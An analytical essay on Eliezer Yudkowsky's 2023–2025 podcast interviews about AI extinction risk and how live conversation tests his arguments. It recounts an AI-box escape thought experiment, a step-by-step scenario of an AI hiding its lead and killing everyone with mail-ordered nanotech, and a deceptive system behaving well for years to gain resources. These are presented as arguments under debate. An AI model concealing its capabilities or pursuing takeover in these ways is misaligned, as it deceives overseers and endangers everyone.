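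The longer version had some value as a lesson in what a large gap in ability means. It lets listeners try persuasion first, as Fridman did, and discover why it is a poor choice, rather than simply being told that a fast mind would avoid relying on people. One regular listener to Fridman's show, who was new to Yudkowsky's work, found the box much more helpful than being told to imagine someone several times cleverer than von Neumann, which "makes my brain shut off". But listeners could get most of that value from the first few minutes, and the later attempts to bring Fridman back were mainly about getting him to say the next line.

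Yudkowsky had avoided this difficulty in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, people on Earth notice stars changing brightness by a factor of exactly 256, in a pattern they recognise as a binary message. They eventually discover that slower and less intelligent beings are running their world as a simulation. Readers side with the humans before realising that the humans are in the position of a captive AI. Yudkowsky controlled every step of the story, including whether any character asked if the plan was ethical. In the interview, he had to get the same effect from Fridman, who was thinking aloud in front of a very large audience.

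Yudkowsky used another analogy that needed no help from Fridman. If you sent the plans for an air conditioner back a thousand years, he said, people could follow every instruction and still not understand why cold air came out. He used this to define magic as something you can see exactly how to do without knowing why it produces the result. The analogy explains why he thinks people could not foresee a superintelligence's methods, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine wanting to escape.

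### Saying what is true or what wins agreement

Yudkowsky told Fridman that he wanted to say what he thought was true, not merely what would win agreement. He said much the same that spring when Dwarkesh Patel asked whether campaigners should save the public's attention for a more dangerous model, such as GPT-6. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of a "galaxy-brained clever political move" to catch popular support at its peak, and told Patel he was just trying to say what he thought.

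The preference fits one of his own arguments about AI. He told Fridman that developers can train a system only on what they can check. If people reward answers that look right to them, a system that gets better at earning rewards will learn to exploit their mistakes. He gave the example of his long disagreement with Paul Christiano. People already struggle to tell which of the two experts has the better argument, so he saw no reason to expect people to be able to judge the arguments of a much cleverer machine.

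Fridman's audience had the same difficulty with Yudkowsky. Their agreement would be weak evidence that he was right, and even weaker if he had set out to win it. His rule therefore protects listeners from one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't give them a way to check his claims, and he could have followed it perfectly and still been mistaken.

Yudkowsky was right to refuse to trim his views to suit the audience, but no one can say everything he believes in three hours, so he still had to decide which steps a newcomer needed first. One listener thought he had failed to do this, because he mentioned instrumental convergence without explaining it well enough for people new to the subject. Without that explanation, an AI seems to need some special reason to come into conflict with humans. Yudkowsky could have chosen a better order without being any less honest, so his refusal to trim his views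 doesn't excuse an explanation that the audience can't follow.

### Young people, death and meaning

Fridman ends many of his interviews by asking guests for advice to young people and for their thoughts on death, love and the meaning of life. These questions are usually a gentle way to finish, but in this interview the first of them came at 3:11:03, after three hours of discussion about human extinction.

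Yudkowsky advised against expecting a long life or postponing happiness to a distant future. When Fridman asked whether there was anything worth fighting for, Yudkowsky said he meant to go down fighting, but found it painful to think about what to tell children and hardly knew how to fight himself. He could suggest only being ready in case he was wrong in some way that left room for hope. He didn't expect a huge public outcry, but if one came, he would want it to lead to shutting down the large clusters of AI chips and funding a crash programme to make humans smarter by biological means. He argued that humans, unlike an AI trained from scratch, already come from a process that sometimes produces kindness.

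Yudkowsky was careful not to suggest that the world would be saved if everyone did their part, though a campaigner would normally have taken the chance to say so. This is the interview's clearest example of him following his rule about truth and agreement, and it left frightened listeners with very little to do. Five weeks earlier, on Bankless, he had placed any hope in a technical solution. He now described what governments and the public might do, but without much confidence that they would do it.

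The chapter on mortality lasts under two minutes. Yudkowsky said he had grown up reading books by transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from ageing and other biological limits, so he had never assumed he would die at around eighty. Fridman raised the common idea that death gives life its meaning. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that life doesn't have to end to be meaningful, it only has to be life. He thought meaning came from what people care about and that nobody would find it written on a stone tablet somewhere in the universe.

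These answers contain no new evidence about AI, but they show that Yudkowsky was alarmed because he valued each of the eight billion lives at stake and wanted them to be much longer than they now are. A reader of "AGI Ruin" could easily miss this, and somebody who talks calmly about everyone dying can seem resigned to it, or even attracted to it.

### What the first listeners thought

The fullest early discussion took place on LessWrong, where readers knew the argument much better than Fridman's usual audience did. They disagreed about how the interview had gone. One called it a wild conversation and was glad Fridman had given Yudkowsky so much time, but felt that Fridman kept changing the subject while Yudkowsky was building towards an important insight. Another found the exchange about the box "pretty painful" and thought Fridman should have had several answers to choose from, since many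 people freeze when asked to invent something on the spot. Someone watching the video noticed that Fridman had his head in his hands at one point.

Not everyone blamed the host. One commenter said that when he gets frustrated with people for not understanding him, he is often just boring them, and that a speaker has to know when to drop an approach. Another thought Yudkowsky conveyed emotion very well but kept assuming knowledge that listeners didn't have. A third said the episode held nothing very new for anyone who had followed the field.

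One listener was amazed by Yudkowsky's story about a parent who told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that a child had fallen ill after eating green potatoes. The chatbot advised calling an ambulance. When the parent said they couldn't afford one, it dropped the subject in its main reply, but the suggested responses underneath included pleas not to give up on the child. The listener couldn't find the source and asked for help, and another reader linked to an earlier discussion.

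The most substantial criticism came from the newcomer who had liked the box. He accepted that it showed what a gap in intelligence means, but said it relied on an unstated assumption that the captive is an alien. Because an AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing, he thought a better comparison was a very fast von Neumann in a world of slower humans, and he doubted that von Neumann would kill everyone. Fridman had raised a similar objection, and Yudkowsky had replied that a system can learn to predict human text without being human inside. That reply shows that training on human writing doesn't guarantee a humanlike mind, but leaves open how different the mind will be. The newcomer still thought, when he left, that the data mattered more than the training method.

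Another objection was to the claim that people can't use AI to solve alignment because they would reward convincing answers over correct ones. A listener pointed out that if he asks for the cube root of 148,877, only 53 will satisfy him, since he can check it. Somebody replied that proposals for controlling a superintelligence are much harder to check than arithmetic. The three-hour conversation did not settle how much of alignment research can be checked as easily as a cube root.

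Listeners also argued about Yudkowsky's motives, after Fridman asked him about ego. One thought he was sincere because nobody would be left to praise him if he were right, and everyone would see his mistake if he were wrong. Another agreed that he was sincere, but noted that his extreme position had brought him influence that a conventional one would not have.

Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied with the interview. When Fridman thanked him, he said, "I do worry I didn't address a whole lot of fundamental questions", and Fridman replied that the conversation was to be continued. A forum member soon wrote a post urging Yudkowsky to accept a second interview, arguing that millions of people listen to the show and some might go on to work on alignment. The first three voters brought the post's score to minus ten without explaining why.

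## What does live conversation do to the precision of the argument?

In July 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in a 158-minute interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A LessWrong reader who thought Garfinkel had been unfair to those arguments recorded an 80-minute video reply, and explained why an interview is harder to examine than an article. He said that few people can put every qualifier in the right place while talking, and that at several points he wasn't sure what Garfinkel meant. Garfinkel hadn't pointed to exact passages, so it was unclear whose version of an argument he was criticising. He had also covered so much that answering him properly was a large task.

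The missing references were the biggest problem. The reader concluded that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's old debate with Hanson, the two places one would expect to find them. The interviewer agreed that podcasts have these drawbacks and pointed to four documents where Garfinkel had written up some of the same material. The reader had dismissed these documents early on, which he now thought might have been a mistake. The interviewer also said most listeners would absorb what they heard and read nothing further.

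Garfinkel was a sceptic, so the defects of the format don't favour one side. They make it harder to tell what anyone has claimed.

### How speech loses precision

A host can make an argument less precise by asking several questions at once. Early in the Bankless interview, Adams asked whether a superintelligence would be a chat box, an oracle, a robot from a secret government laboratory or something a person might create by accident in a dorm room, and then asked what "AGI" and "superintelligence" meant. Yudkowsky usefully spent several minutes distinguishing the two terms, but nobody returned to whether someone could build a superintelligence in a dorm room. If a student can do it, the shutdown that Yudkowsky later called for would be nearly impossible to enforce, whereas governments can find the builders if only companies with huge clusters of chips can do it. He later described a disaster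 that starts in a well-funded laboratory, but listeners had to work out for themselves that this answered part of Adams's question.

Guests sometimes answer a related question instead of the one they were asked. When Garfinkel's interviewer asked him to suppose that narrow AI systems had become very good at programming AI, he answered more broadly, about AI doing science. The LessWrong reader thought the interviewer should have pressed him on this. AI that improves AI is the case people worry about most, because it could speed up its own progress.

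Speakers also borrow each other's words. Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that an AI would neither hate them nor love them. Later, when Adams asked about good AIs fighting evil ones, he replied that "the first very powerful AI is evil". Everyone in the conversation probably knew what he meant, but somebody who heard only that answer would think he meant that the AI would hate people. He was also loose with a number. He said that the nuclear weapons in his analogy needed a billion tons of laundry detergent, and a few minutes later he said a billion pounds, which is about two thousand times less. The slip is harmless in an analogy, but he could have made the same one with a figure about real AI, and nobody would have stopped him.

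People drop qualifiers when they repeat someone else's claim. Yudkowsky had said that he was certainly wrong about something and that he still had some hope. In the later session, Adams read out a listener's question about why AI would "undoubtedly" kill us, and Yudkowsky answered without objecting to the word.

Other words were never defined. After Yudkowsky credited Paul Christiano with "a coherent technical view", a reader on LessWrong asked what "technical" meant if it excluded François Chollet, who wrote a widely used programming library for neural networks and designed ARC, a well-known test of reasoning in AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had easily refuted Chollet's ideas in an earlier essay, but he did not define "technical". The reader pointed out that many people with technical views would not call Yudkowsky's arguments technical either.

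A speaker in a live conversation can't stop to look something up. In the question session, Yudkowsky argued that OpenAI's safety staff had little influence on its products. He credited Christiano with inventing the key technique behind ChatGPT, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, and said he didn't think this had gone through OpenAI. He added that he hadn't checked and that somebody might correct him. Christiano had worked on the technique at OpenAI, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's point. A writer could have quickly checked this before publishing.

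### When an analogy replaces a premise

To explain why an AI would probably not share our values, Yudkowsky asked the Bankless hosts to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope called this "extremely misleading" in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope studies how people and AI systems acquire values, and puts his p(doom) at around 5 percent.

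Pope expects engineers to draw AIs from a very small region of the sphere, fairly close to us, rather than from anywhere inside it, as the sphere suggests. He argues that few ways of learning work well, and that today's best AI systems learn much as the brain does, mostly by predicting what comes next and partly from rewards. They are also trained mostly on human writing. As evidence that similar training produces similar networks, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

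That experiment concerns how networks recognise images and doesn't show what a powerful AI would want, so Pope's own picture needs more support than he gave it. But his objection shows that the sphere image hid a premise. The danger depends on how different from us the minds people actually build will be, and we can't infer that from the size of the whole sphere.

He had a different problem with one of Yudkowsky's rocket analogies. When Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky said it would look like him being wrong. He added, roughly, that he was certainly wrong about something and would have to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He then mentioned the people who don't think alignment will be all that hard, before saying that somebody building the first rocket should expect to make mistakes but would be surprised by one that made it fly twice as high on half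 the fuel.

When Pope watched this, he took the builder to be Yudkowsky. Only after transcribing the passage did he notice that the phrase about optimists could begin a new sentence, which would make them the builders. In writing, Yudkowsky would have had to choose between the two readings by placing a full stop. Pope did not object to the version about optimists, because an optimist who finds an error in his plans should become more worried. But if Yudkowsky was talking about himself, Pope thought he had the comparison backwards. Yudkowsky is the bystander who says the rocket will explode, and if he turns out to misunderstand rockets, a safe flight becomes more likely. Pope decided that Yudkowsky did mean himself, and said he was baffled by it.

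### Where conversation adds precision

Writers seldom find out how readers have misunderstood them. The Bankless hosts kept restating Yudkowsky's ideas in their own words, so he could hear their mistakes and correct them. His correction of Hoffman's word "enslave" mattered because an AI that wanted slaves would have a reason to keep people alive, and the AI he was describing had none.

Earlier in the conversation, Adams suggested that a superintelligence would know all our moves in advance. Yudkowsky said it would only have good estimates of what we might do, and would have prepared for our best options. Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend, because a critic can't refute it by pointing out that nobody can predict everything.

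Hoffman also misunderstood the analogy of the detergent bombs that could ignite the atmosphere, taking it to mean that everyone trying to make money from ChatGPT was bringing the fire closer. Yudkowsky replied that people could run ChatGPT as often as they liked, and that the danger came from laboratories building ever more powerful systems. In the question session, Hoffman decided that the answer was to keep AI research secret. "No, no, no, no," said Yudkowsky, who thought that secrecy would kill everyone too and that publishing everything was just a less dignified way to die.

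Adams asked a rather vague question about warning signs, and Yudkowsky offered to put it more formally. This led to the most precise claim in the interview, that superintelligence will kill everyone before lesser AIs have killed one million people. The claim rules out a future in which weaker systems do damage on the scale of a pandemic and frighten governments into acting in time.

Even this version has no date or probability attached, and it isn't clear which deaths count. Deaths in a war fought partly with autonomous weapons might qualify, or deaths in an epidemic that somebody started with a chatbot's help. Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty a little earlier, when he imagined robotic cars killing a hundred thousand people and predicted that nobody would blame general AI. He had also complained that health authorities learned very little after COVID killed a million people. By that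 reasoning, a disaster large enough to disprove his claim might still not serve as a warning.

Adams called the claim fairly precise and asked what it was based on. Yudkowsky cited the game of Go. Programs had gone from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year. A year or so after that, a new system, AlphaGo Zero, had taught itself without studying any human games. He half remembered a joke that it had been equal to a human player for about 30 minutes, on a particular floor of its makers' building.

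This gave critics something definite to examine. Pope replied that performance on a single task often jumps, while average performance over many tasks rises much more smoothly. He imagined a program that learns in about a second to sort lists better than any human, which nobody would take as a sign that general intelligence will arrive as suddenly. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because Go has exact rules for who has won, so the program could play itself endlessly and score every game. No one can automatically generate and score a million scientific discoveries.

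Pope is right that Go is a poor guide to general intelligence, but the claim about a million deaths could still hold without the Go example. A commenter on the Bankless transcript pointed out that a smooth average is little help in predicting one ability, such as deception, and a single ability might be enough to make a system dangerous.

### The scenario in which everyone dies at once

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration on Bankless was the AI that kills everyone at once with microscopic machines. Step by step, it went roughly like this:

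1. A laboratory buys far more chips, or finds a better method, and its AI becomes good enough to write the next AI.
2. The improvements snowball until the AI has an immense technological lead, which it keeps quiet about.
3. It emails instructions to companies that make DNA and proteins to order. It pays somebody to mix together what arrives in the post.
4. The result is a microscopic factory. A living cell builds with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape, but this factory builds with a much stronger, diamond-like material.
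5. The factory makes artificial bacteria that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.
6. A couple of days later, everybody on Earth falls over dead in the same second.

Yudkowsky immediately added that this was what an AI would do if it were only as smart as he was, and that a smarter one might find a better way. His written versions, such as the one in "AGI Ruin", describe much the same plan, but he first tells readers that it is a lower bound, which a smarter mind could at least match. On Bankless, he gave the qualification only after describing the deaths. In the later question session, a listener objected to the "perfect killing virus" in Yudkowsky's doomsday scenario. The scenario had not included a virus, but neither Yudkowsky nor the hosts corrected him.

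The prediction is that an AI far more capable than humanity, with no concern for people, would kill them. The mail-order DNA, the diamond bacteria and the couple of days illustrate one way it might happen. Each extra detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told, because every detail has to be right. Showing that diamond bacteria can't work therefore hardly weakens the prediction. But the couple of days matters a great deal if every route to physical power takes years of laboratory work, because people would then have a chance to notice and respond.

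An engineer on LessWrong similarly argued that no AI could invent such machines just by thinking about what humans already know, because much of our knowledge of biology is guesswork with hidden errors. He thought the AI would first need large robotic laboratories to gather new data. The biologist who had complained that Yudkowsky treated possibilities as certainties made the related point that some things may be impossible however long one thinks about them. For example, he said, a perfect Go player would still lose to a strong program after giving it a head start of 20 stones.

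One of the engineer's opponents, who has a doctorate in computer science and shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, said he would not defend the interview's very short timeline. He also noticed that it was unclear when the couple of days began. In the transcript, the phrase follows the sentence about bacteria copying themselves, so the period may begin with the copying and exclude everything the AI did beforehand.

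He defended a slower scenario, in which a deceptive system only slightly better than humans could behave almost perfectly for ten years. People would gladly give it more chips, money and robots, until the limits the engineer was relying on were gone. There would be no sudden attack, and people would have plenty of time to see that AI was becoming powerful, but they might see no reason to stop it. Somebody who heard only the podcast could easily think he had rejected the whole argument when he rejected the two days.

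Yudkowsky gave his fullest support for the scenario in the question session, when he referred listeners to *Nanosystems*, a book by Eric Drexler that analyses what machines built atom by atom could do. A sceptic can check Drexler's calculations, unlike most of the interview. But the calculations cover what such machines could do once they existed. They don't show how quickly an AI could design and build the first one, which is what the engineer questioning Yudkowsky was asking.

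### Is a podcast a fair target for technical criticism?

Pope wrote his objections partly because he had heard that optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. He went through the episode in order, quoting passages and answering each one. His longest answer concerned Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky had said on the show that our ancestors evolved to want honey, fruit and cooked gazelle, but that ice cream, invented later, suited those tastes better than any of them.

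Pope thinks the comparison matches evolution with the wrong part of AI training. Genes set up a person's ability to learn, as a programmer's code sets up an AI's. What a person learns is stored in the connections of the brain, and what an AI learns in its billions of adjustable numbers. Evolution selects genes, and every child has to start learning again, but AI training changes those numbers directly.

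Pope sees the gazelle hunter and the ice cream eater as two learners who grew up in different surroundings, rather than as one trained system that began to behave strangely when its surroundings changed, as people fear AI will. The modern person likes ice cream because eating it set off the brain's reward circuits, and people tend to repeat what has been rewarded. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, though he admits this may not be easy.

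A commenter replied that the difficulty is more fundamental. In the ancestral environment, "eat what is nourishing" and "eat what is sweet and fatty" picked out nearly the same foods, so no example from that time could show which rule a learner meant to seek nourishing food had picked up. The rules clearly disagreed only after people invented foods like ice cream. AI developers have the same problem whenever two rules agree on all the training examples and disagree later. Pope had a good case that evolution can't tell us how often this will happen in AI, but the problem doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

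Yudkowsky's first response was "This is kinda long." He asked Pope for his strongest point, and said he was surprised that anyone would choose to engage with an unscripted talk meant to introduce his ideas to laypeople. He said a critic who wanted to grapple with the ideas should pick an item from the numbered list in "AGI Ruin". Pope answered that he had already done so seven months earlier, in a post about the item on evolution. That post had since attracted less than 5 percent as many comments as the new one had received in a day.

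The argument Pope called his strongest, about self-improvement, turned out to rest on a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that Go programs weren't the kind of AI that improves itself, or even gets smarter as it runs, as people do during their lives. Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't get better at learning during training, and explained at length why they do. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant a finished model doesn't get smarter with use.

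The transcript supports Yudkowsky, since he had contrasted evolving people with running them over their lifetimes. But Pope had read the Sequences, "AGI Ruin" and much more of Yudkowsky's work, and still hadn't realized that this was the comparison. A crypto investor hearing it once at normal speed was much less likely to understand it.

Pope added the correction to his post and argued that the corrected claim was wrong too. Yudkowsky had implied that progress might become even more sudden once AI systems could learn while in use. Pope said developers already knew how to build such systems and mostly chose not to. AlphaGo Zero's makers could have had it learn from single moves during a game instead of waiting for the result. OpenAI could keep training a model while each customer talked to it, but this would cost more and would let malicious users feed it bad data. Researchers who had built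 systems that learn continuously had not found that they learned dramatically faster. This left a real disagreement about whether better continual learning will bring steady gains or a sudden leap. The two men identified it in a few written comments, after it had stayed unclear through more than an hour and a half of speech.

Other readers argued over whether Pope should have written about the podcast. One said that Bankless listeners had no way of knowing about the list, because Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned it on the show. Another pointed out that Pope did know about it. Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had already debated critics such as Christiano at great length and couldn't be expected to answer everybody. Someone else thought the post was meant to influence the public rather than Yudkowsky, who had gone on the show to influence public opinion about AI himself.

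That last argument is the best reason to think it fair to criticize the episode. Far more people hear a popular podcast than read a list of 40-odd numbered points on a forum, and they deserve to know if something they heard was wrong. But a mistake on a podcast counts against the written case only if the same mistake appears there. Pope's objection about evolution applies to the written case because Yudkowsky makes the comparison in his list as well, but the original objection about self-improvement does not, since it was aimed at something Yudkowsky hadn't meant.

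### What a transcript can repair

Pope had to transcribe the episode to quote it in such detail, and readers needed a transcript of their own to judge the dispute. A transcript lets people reread a sentence and quote it exactly, but making a reliable one takes a lot of work. The volunteer who worked on the question session's transcript for more than eight hours corrected only the words that the software had misheard, and was then too numb to fix much else.

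Readers soon found more errors. In the first transcript of the interview, Enrico Fermi talked about "fish-and-chain" reactions instead of fission chain reactions. That mistake was forgivable because the phrases sound alike, but others were harder to spot.

The transcript contained errors that a reader could have quoted in good faith. It credited Yudkowsky with saying that everyone there was a crypto investor, which Adams had said. It credited Adams with saying "How the heck would I know?" about how close superintelligence was, which Yudkowsky had said. It also misquoted Yudkowsky's hope that progress would stop with "this or the next generation" of AI as a statement that this was like the next generation.

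Rob Bensinger, a staff member at MIRI, posted a much better transcript of both sessions. The people who published the first transcript missed his message and adopted his corrections only months later. Some gaps remain, marked with question marks where the audio skipped.

Editors also have to decide how much to correct the speaker. Yudkowsky called Chollet "Francis", and a reader who pointed out the mistake added that correcting it would make the transcript less accurate. The name remains "Francis" in the transcript. Yudkowsky also praised people in "crypto" who are good at breaking things, meaning cryptography. Because he was on a cryptocurrency show, the corrected text adds the missing letters in brackets. This clarifies his meaning but hides how the remark may have sounded to the audience.

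Speakers in live conversation may leave terms undefined, and even a perfect transcript can't supply the missing definitions. After Yudkowsky's four-hour interview with Dwarkesh Patel, one reader wondered whether augmenting humans, which he had proposed as a way out of the danger, meant higher productivity, new drugs or help with inventing technology. Another found it hard to search the transcript for new arguments, partly because people don't speak in grammatical sentences. This reader wished that Yudkowsky had spent the time on a complete, "citable, attackable" paper with definitions, references and open peer review.

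## How do hosts push back, and which ways of doing so test the argument?

To test the extinction argument, a host has to get the guest to show which premises the conclusion depends on, and ideally the two of them find a crux. A host can object for hours without doing this. Dwarkesh Patel came closest in his April 2023 interview with Yudkowsky, partly because he listed his own cruxes out loud.

### Patel's reasons for hope

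Patel's conversation with Yudkowsky lasted about four hours. In his description of the episode, which the LessWrong post *eliezer on the lunar society podcast* reproduces, Patel directs busy listeners to the 69 minutes beginning at 2:35:00, where he goes through his main reasons for thinking doom unlikely. He told Yudkowsky that if any one of them was right, doom would be much less likely.

Patel began by saying that he generally distrusted reasoning from first principles to wild conclusions. Yudkowsky answered that what Patel regarded as normal was a tiny flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old. Patel said a theologian could use the same reply to defend the rapture. When Yudkowsky objected that the rapture violates the laws of physics, Patel switched his example to tiny machines that copy themselves until the whole world is goo. Yudkowsky then asked whether Patel believed that, in the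 long run, intelligent things designing other intelligent things would take over from things that merely copy themselves. Patel said yes, and Yudkowsky replied that Patel therefore already believed in a change so vast that his own scepticism would rule it out.

Patel called this a good point, but said it left open how and when the change would happen. It also left open whether people would survive, which was the question. Still, he could no longer dismiss the argument just because its conclusion was strange, and had to say what was wrong with it.

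Patel next suggested that alignment might turn out to be easier than people think, because few people had worked on it and today's models start from human writing. Yudkowsky sketched a way it could work. About a dozen well-chosen people would teach a model to recognise kindness and valid argument. Developers would use that model to filter the training data, and train a new system only on what passed. If they didn't push the new system too far, it might become "a genuine ally". Patel found this rather compelling and asked why Yudkowsky didn't give it even a 1 percent chance. Yudkowsky said it was much like what he had hoped for in 2003, and that he had never heard the people running the laboratories propose anything similar.

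A few minutes later, Patel asked the question again about another plan, in which an AI slightly ahead of humans in science could help people align its successor or make humans smarter. Yudkowsky preferred making humans smarter. When Patel pressed him on why even that didn't reach 1 percent, he said that it did. He thought it had possibly more than a 10 percent chance of being technically feasible, if people looked in just the right direction. But he put the chance of a worldwide shutdown below 50 percent, and if one happened, he also gave less than even odds that governments would have a plan for getting out of it safely.

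This was the most useful exchange of the interview because it showed that much of Yudkowsky's pessimism was about people. He thought there might be a way to succeed, but that the laboratories and governments wouldn't take it. An answer he gave two and a half hours earlier could have left listeners thinking that success was technically hopeless. Patel had asked whether learning from human text at least made a good outcome more likely than starting from something untouched by human psychology, and Yudkowsky had said it might be ten times more likely, "0% instead of 0%".

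Patel recognised the crux when he said he would dispute how many things the world as a whole had to get right. Listeners can look for evidence about this without understanding neural networks, because it depends on what companies and governments do. But Patel immediately moved on to his next reason, so neither man said what a government would have to do to change Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Year of grace

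Patel had also argued that abilities were growing gradually. He thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was smaller than the step from chimpanzee to human, so there might be a period when AIs were about as clever as people and people could keep them in check, as they do powerful humans. Yudkowsky granted that such a period might last a year, but asked what Patel would do in that year to stop everyone dying the year after.

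Patel suggested that progress might slow once AIs were slightly above human level, because they learn from human text. Yudkowsky answered with the example of hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from pieces of text. Calculating a hash is easy, but recovering the text from it can be practically impossible. He said that somewhere on the internet there is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A system that predicted the next word perfectly would have to work out the text from the hash, which no human can do. Text on the internet also includes the results of experiments, which people obtained through a great deal of work and couldn't have guessed.

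Patel admitted that he wasn't sure he saw the computer science, but he agreed after hearing the example. The example shows that predicting human text perfectly would take more than human intelligence, but not that training will get a model that far. Yudkowsky allowed that there might not be enough text of this kind for the method to work. Patel could have kept a weaker objection, that progress might slow in practice even though nothing forces it to stop at human level.

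The hardest argument for both of them was about what AIs will want. Patel thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that a system trained on human writing would sympathise with human motives. Yudkowsky told him to name three possible goals, or even one, that human flourishing would best satisfy. Patel suggested that an AI might keep people in a zoo, then withdrew the word when Yudkowsky pointed out that this didn't sound like flourishing. Instead, he said that spruce trees are still here even though humans have had general intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years.

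Yudkowsky replied that Patel had chosen spruce trees knowing that some people happen to like them, which was like firing an arrow and then drawing a circle around where it landed. He added that even an AI that wanted to keep humans for its own reasons might keep them in a way they would hate, such as making them live the same day over and over, or might find that bacteria served its purpose just as well. Patel acknowledged that this was the better argument.

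The host still wanted to know where they should look for evidence about general intelligence if the one example we have didn't count. Yudkowsky told him to look at the mechanism. If people who have never been to school take a carpentry test, he said, the high scorers will be good at carpentry. But if you start paying for high scores, people will study for the test and outscore the real carpenters while being worse at the job. He thought human desires had similarly diverged from reproduction as people gained more options, and he expected the same of an AI as it became more capable.

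Patel's last comparison was with dogs. He asked whether dogs bred to be both cleverer and friendlier would end up wanting to get rid of us. Yudkowsky expected the project to go badly once the dogs were smart enough to understand it and fool their breeders. But he thought he might succeed himself, given thousands of years and no ethical limits, and that it would be easier than training an AI because dogs' brains are similar to ours. When Patel joked that they needed ultra-smart dogs to help with alignment, Yudkowsky replied, "There's no time." So he accepted that careful selection could perhaps produce a friendly mind cleverer than its makers. He objected that AI developers have a worse method and much less time, which is a narrower claim than one about nearly all possible minds.

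### The objection Patel kept

Near the end, Patel returned to a complaint he had made before starting on his list. He said Yudkowsky's theory made one astonishing prediction, that everyone will die, but gave no way to check it sooner. He imagined an economist who says that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years. Asked what will happen first, the economist says there are many paths and they all end in collapse. Patel said he would want some earlier predictions before believing the economist.

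Yudkowsky wished he had some predictions to offer, but said it is often easier to predict where things end up than how they get there. Some good theories explain much more than they predict. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where to find Neptune. Darwin had no similar success to show sceptics, though people could see afterwards how well his theory fitted the facts. No one else's theory had predicted what GPT-4 would be able to do, either. Patel mentioned scaling laws, which researchers use to predict how a model's errors at guessing text will fall as they add computing power and data. Yudkowsky agreed that the errors had followed the curve, but said he knew of no one who could have predicted which abilities would come with the lower error rates.

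Yudkowsky also denied that he was making a bold prediction. On his view, the strong claim is that humans will survive. He compared people who give even odds of a good outcome to someone who thinks he has a 50 percent chance of winning the lottery because he either will or won't. Yudkowsky said he had no grand theory of how AI would go. He said he took other people's theories, which he considered too narrow, and challenged them until they failed. That left him uncertain over a huge range of outcomes, very few of which included humans.

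This was the deepest disagreement in the interview, and the two men didn't resolve it. Patel said he rejected the lottery analogy but didn't explain why. He could have said that we know how many tickets a lottery has and that each has the same chance, whereas nobody has comparable information about the goals that training can produce. Yudkowsky is right that survival would be a lucky draw if the goals that training produces are almost random, but not if training favours goals like ours. Both men's positions therefore depend on how training works, which researchers were already disputing.

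Patel did far better than most hosts because he asked follow-up questions and admitted when he had lost a point. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum found the interview a more efficient way to learn Yudkowsky's views than Yudkowsky's own posts, but hoped future conversations would have more knowledgeable opponents. He suggested the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

### When the guest asks the host for reasons

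Economist Russ Roberts interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast EconTalk in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), a 78-minute episode released on 8 May. A listener described the interview that week in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion site The Motte. By his account, Roberts asked the natural opening question, why Yudkowsky thought AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky asked Roberts to explain why it wouldn't, and offered to find flaws in his answer. The listener said that Roberts didn't have strong reasons and that the two repeated this exchange a couple more times.

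The listener was mostly convinced of the danger, but he called Yudkowsky's conversation with Roberts a "train wreck". Roberts still wasn't convinced at the end, and the listener was sure that newcomers would think Yudkowsky a crank. He advised Yudkowsky to prepare a jargon-free explanation of about five minutes and practise it on people who had never read the Sequences. The details could come later, in response to questions. He thought Yudkowsky had done this very well with Patel, who knew more and asked better questions.

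On both shows, Yudkowsky put the burden on the host to say how humanity would survive, because he believes survival is the claim that needs defending. Patel had brought several theories, so this produced real arguments. Roberts was asking for an explanation, so Yudkowsky could only refute what Roberts made up on the spot. Listeners learned that Roberts had no good reason for doubt, but not whether someone else had one or why they should have been worried in the first place.

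Someone else in the thread said that Yudkowsky shifts the burden of proof, and that a host could undermine his argument by pressing for details or by asking what would prove it wrong. Patel had tried both. Asking what would prove it wrong was more productive, since Yudkowsky admitted that he could predict very little about the years before the disaster. Roberts could have asked the same question without knowing any more about AI. But a host also has to keep people listening, and one admirer of EconTalk said he had skipped the episode because he was tired of hearing about doom.

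Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, announced his own appearance on EconTalk the same month. According to the show's summary, he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk. The earlier guest had put the burden of proof on the doubters instead. Roberts's audience heard both positions within a month, but the two men appeared separately and so couldn't challenge each other's reasons.

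In August, Roberts spoke for 97 minutes with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Yudkowsky's concern. EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023) covers the state of AI, where it is heading, and why so many clever people expect it to save humanity rather than destroy it. By then Roberts had interviewed two people who thought disaster likely and one who wanted better arguments for it, so regular listeners got a wider view than those who heard only the May interview with Yudkowsky.

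### Klein and the well-behaved chatbot

Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025, after the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One LessWrong commenter thought Klein had always been among the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to the danger. Several listeners gave similar summaries of Klein's objection. He said developers can already get current systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, and asked why repeatedly giving feedback and releasing a slightly better system wouldn't take them a long way.

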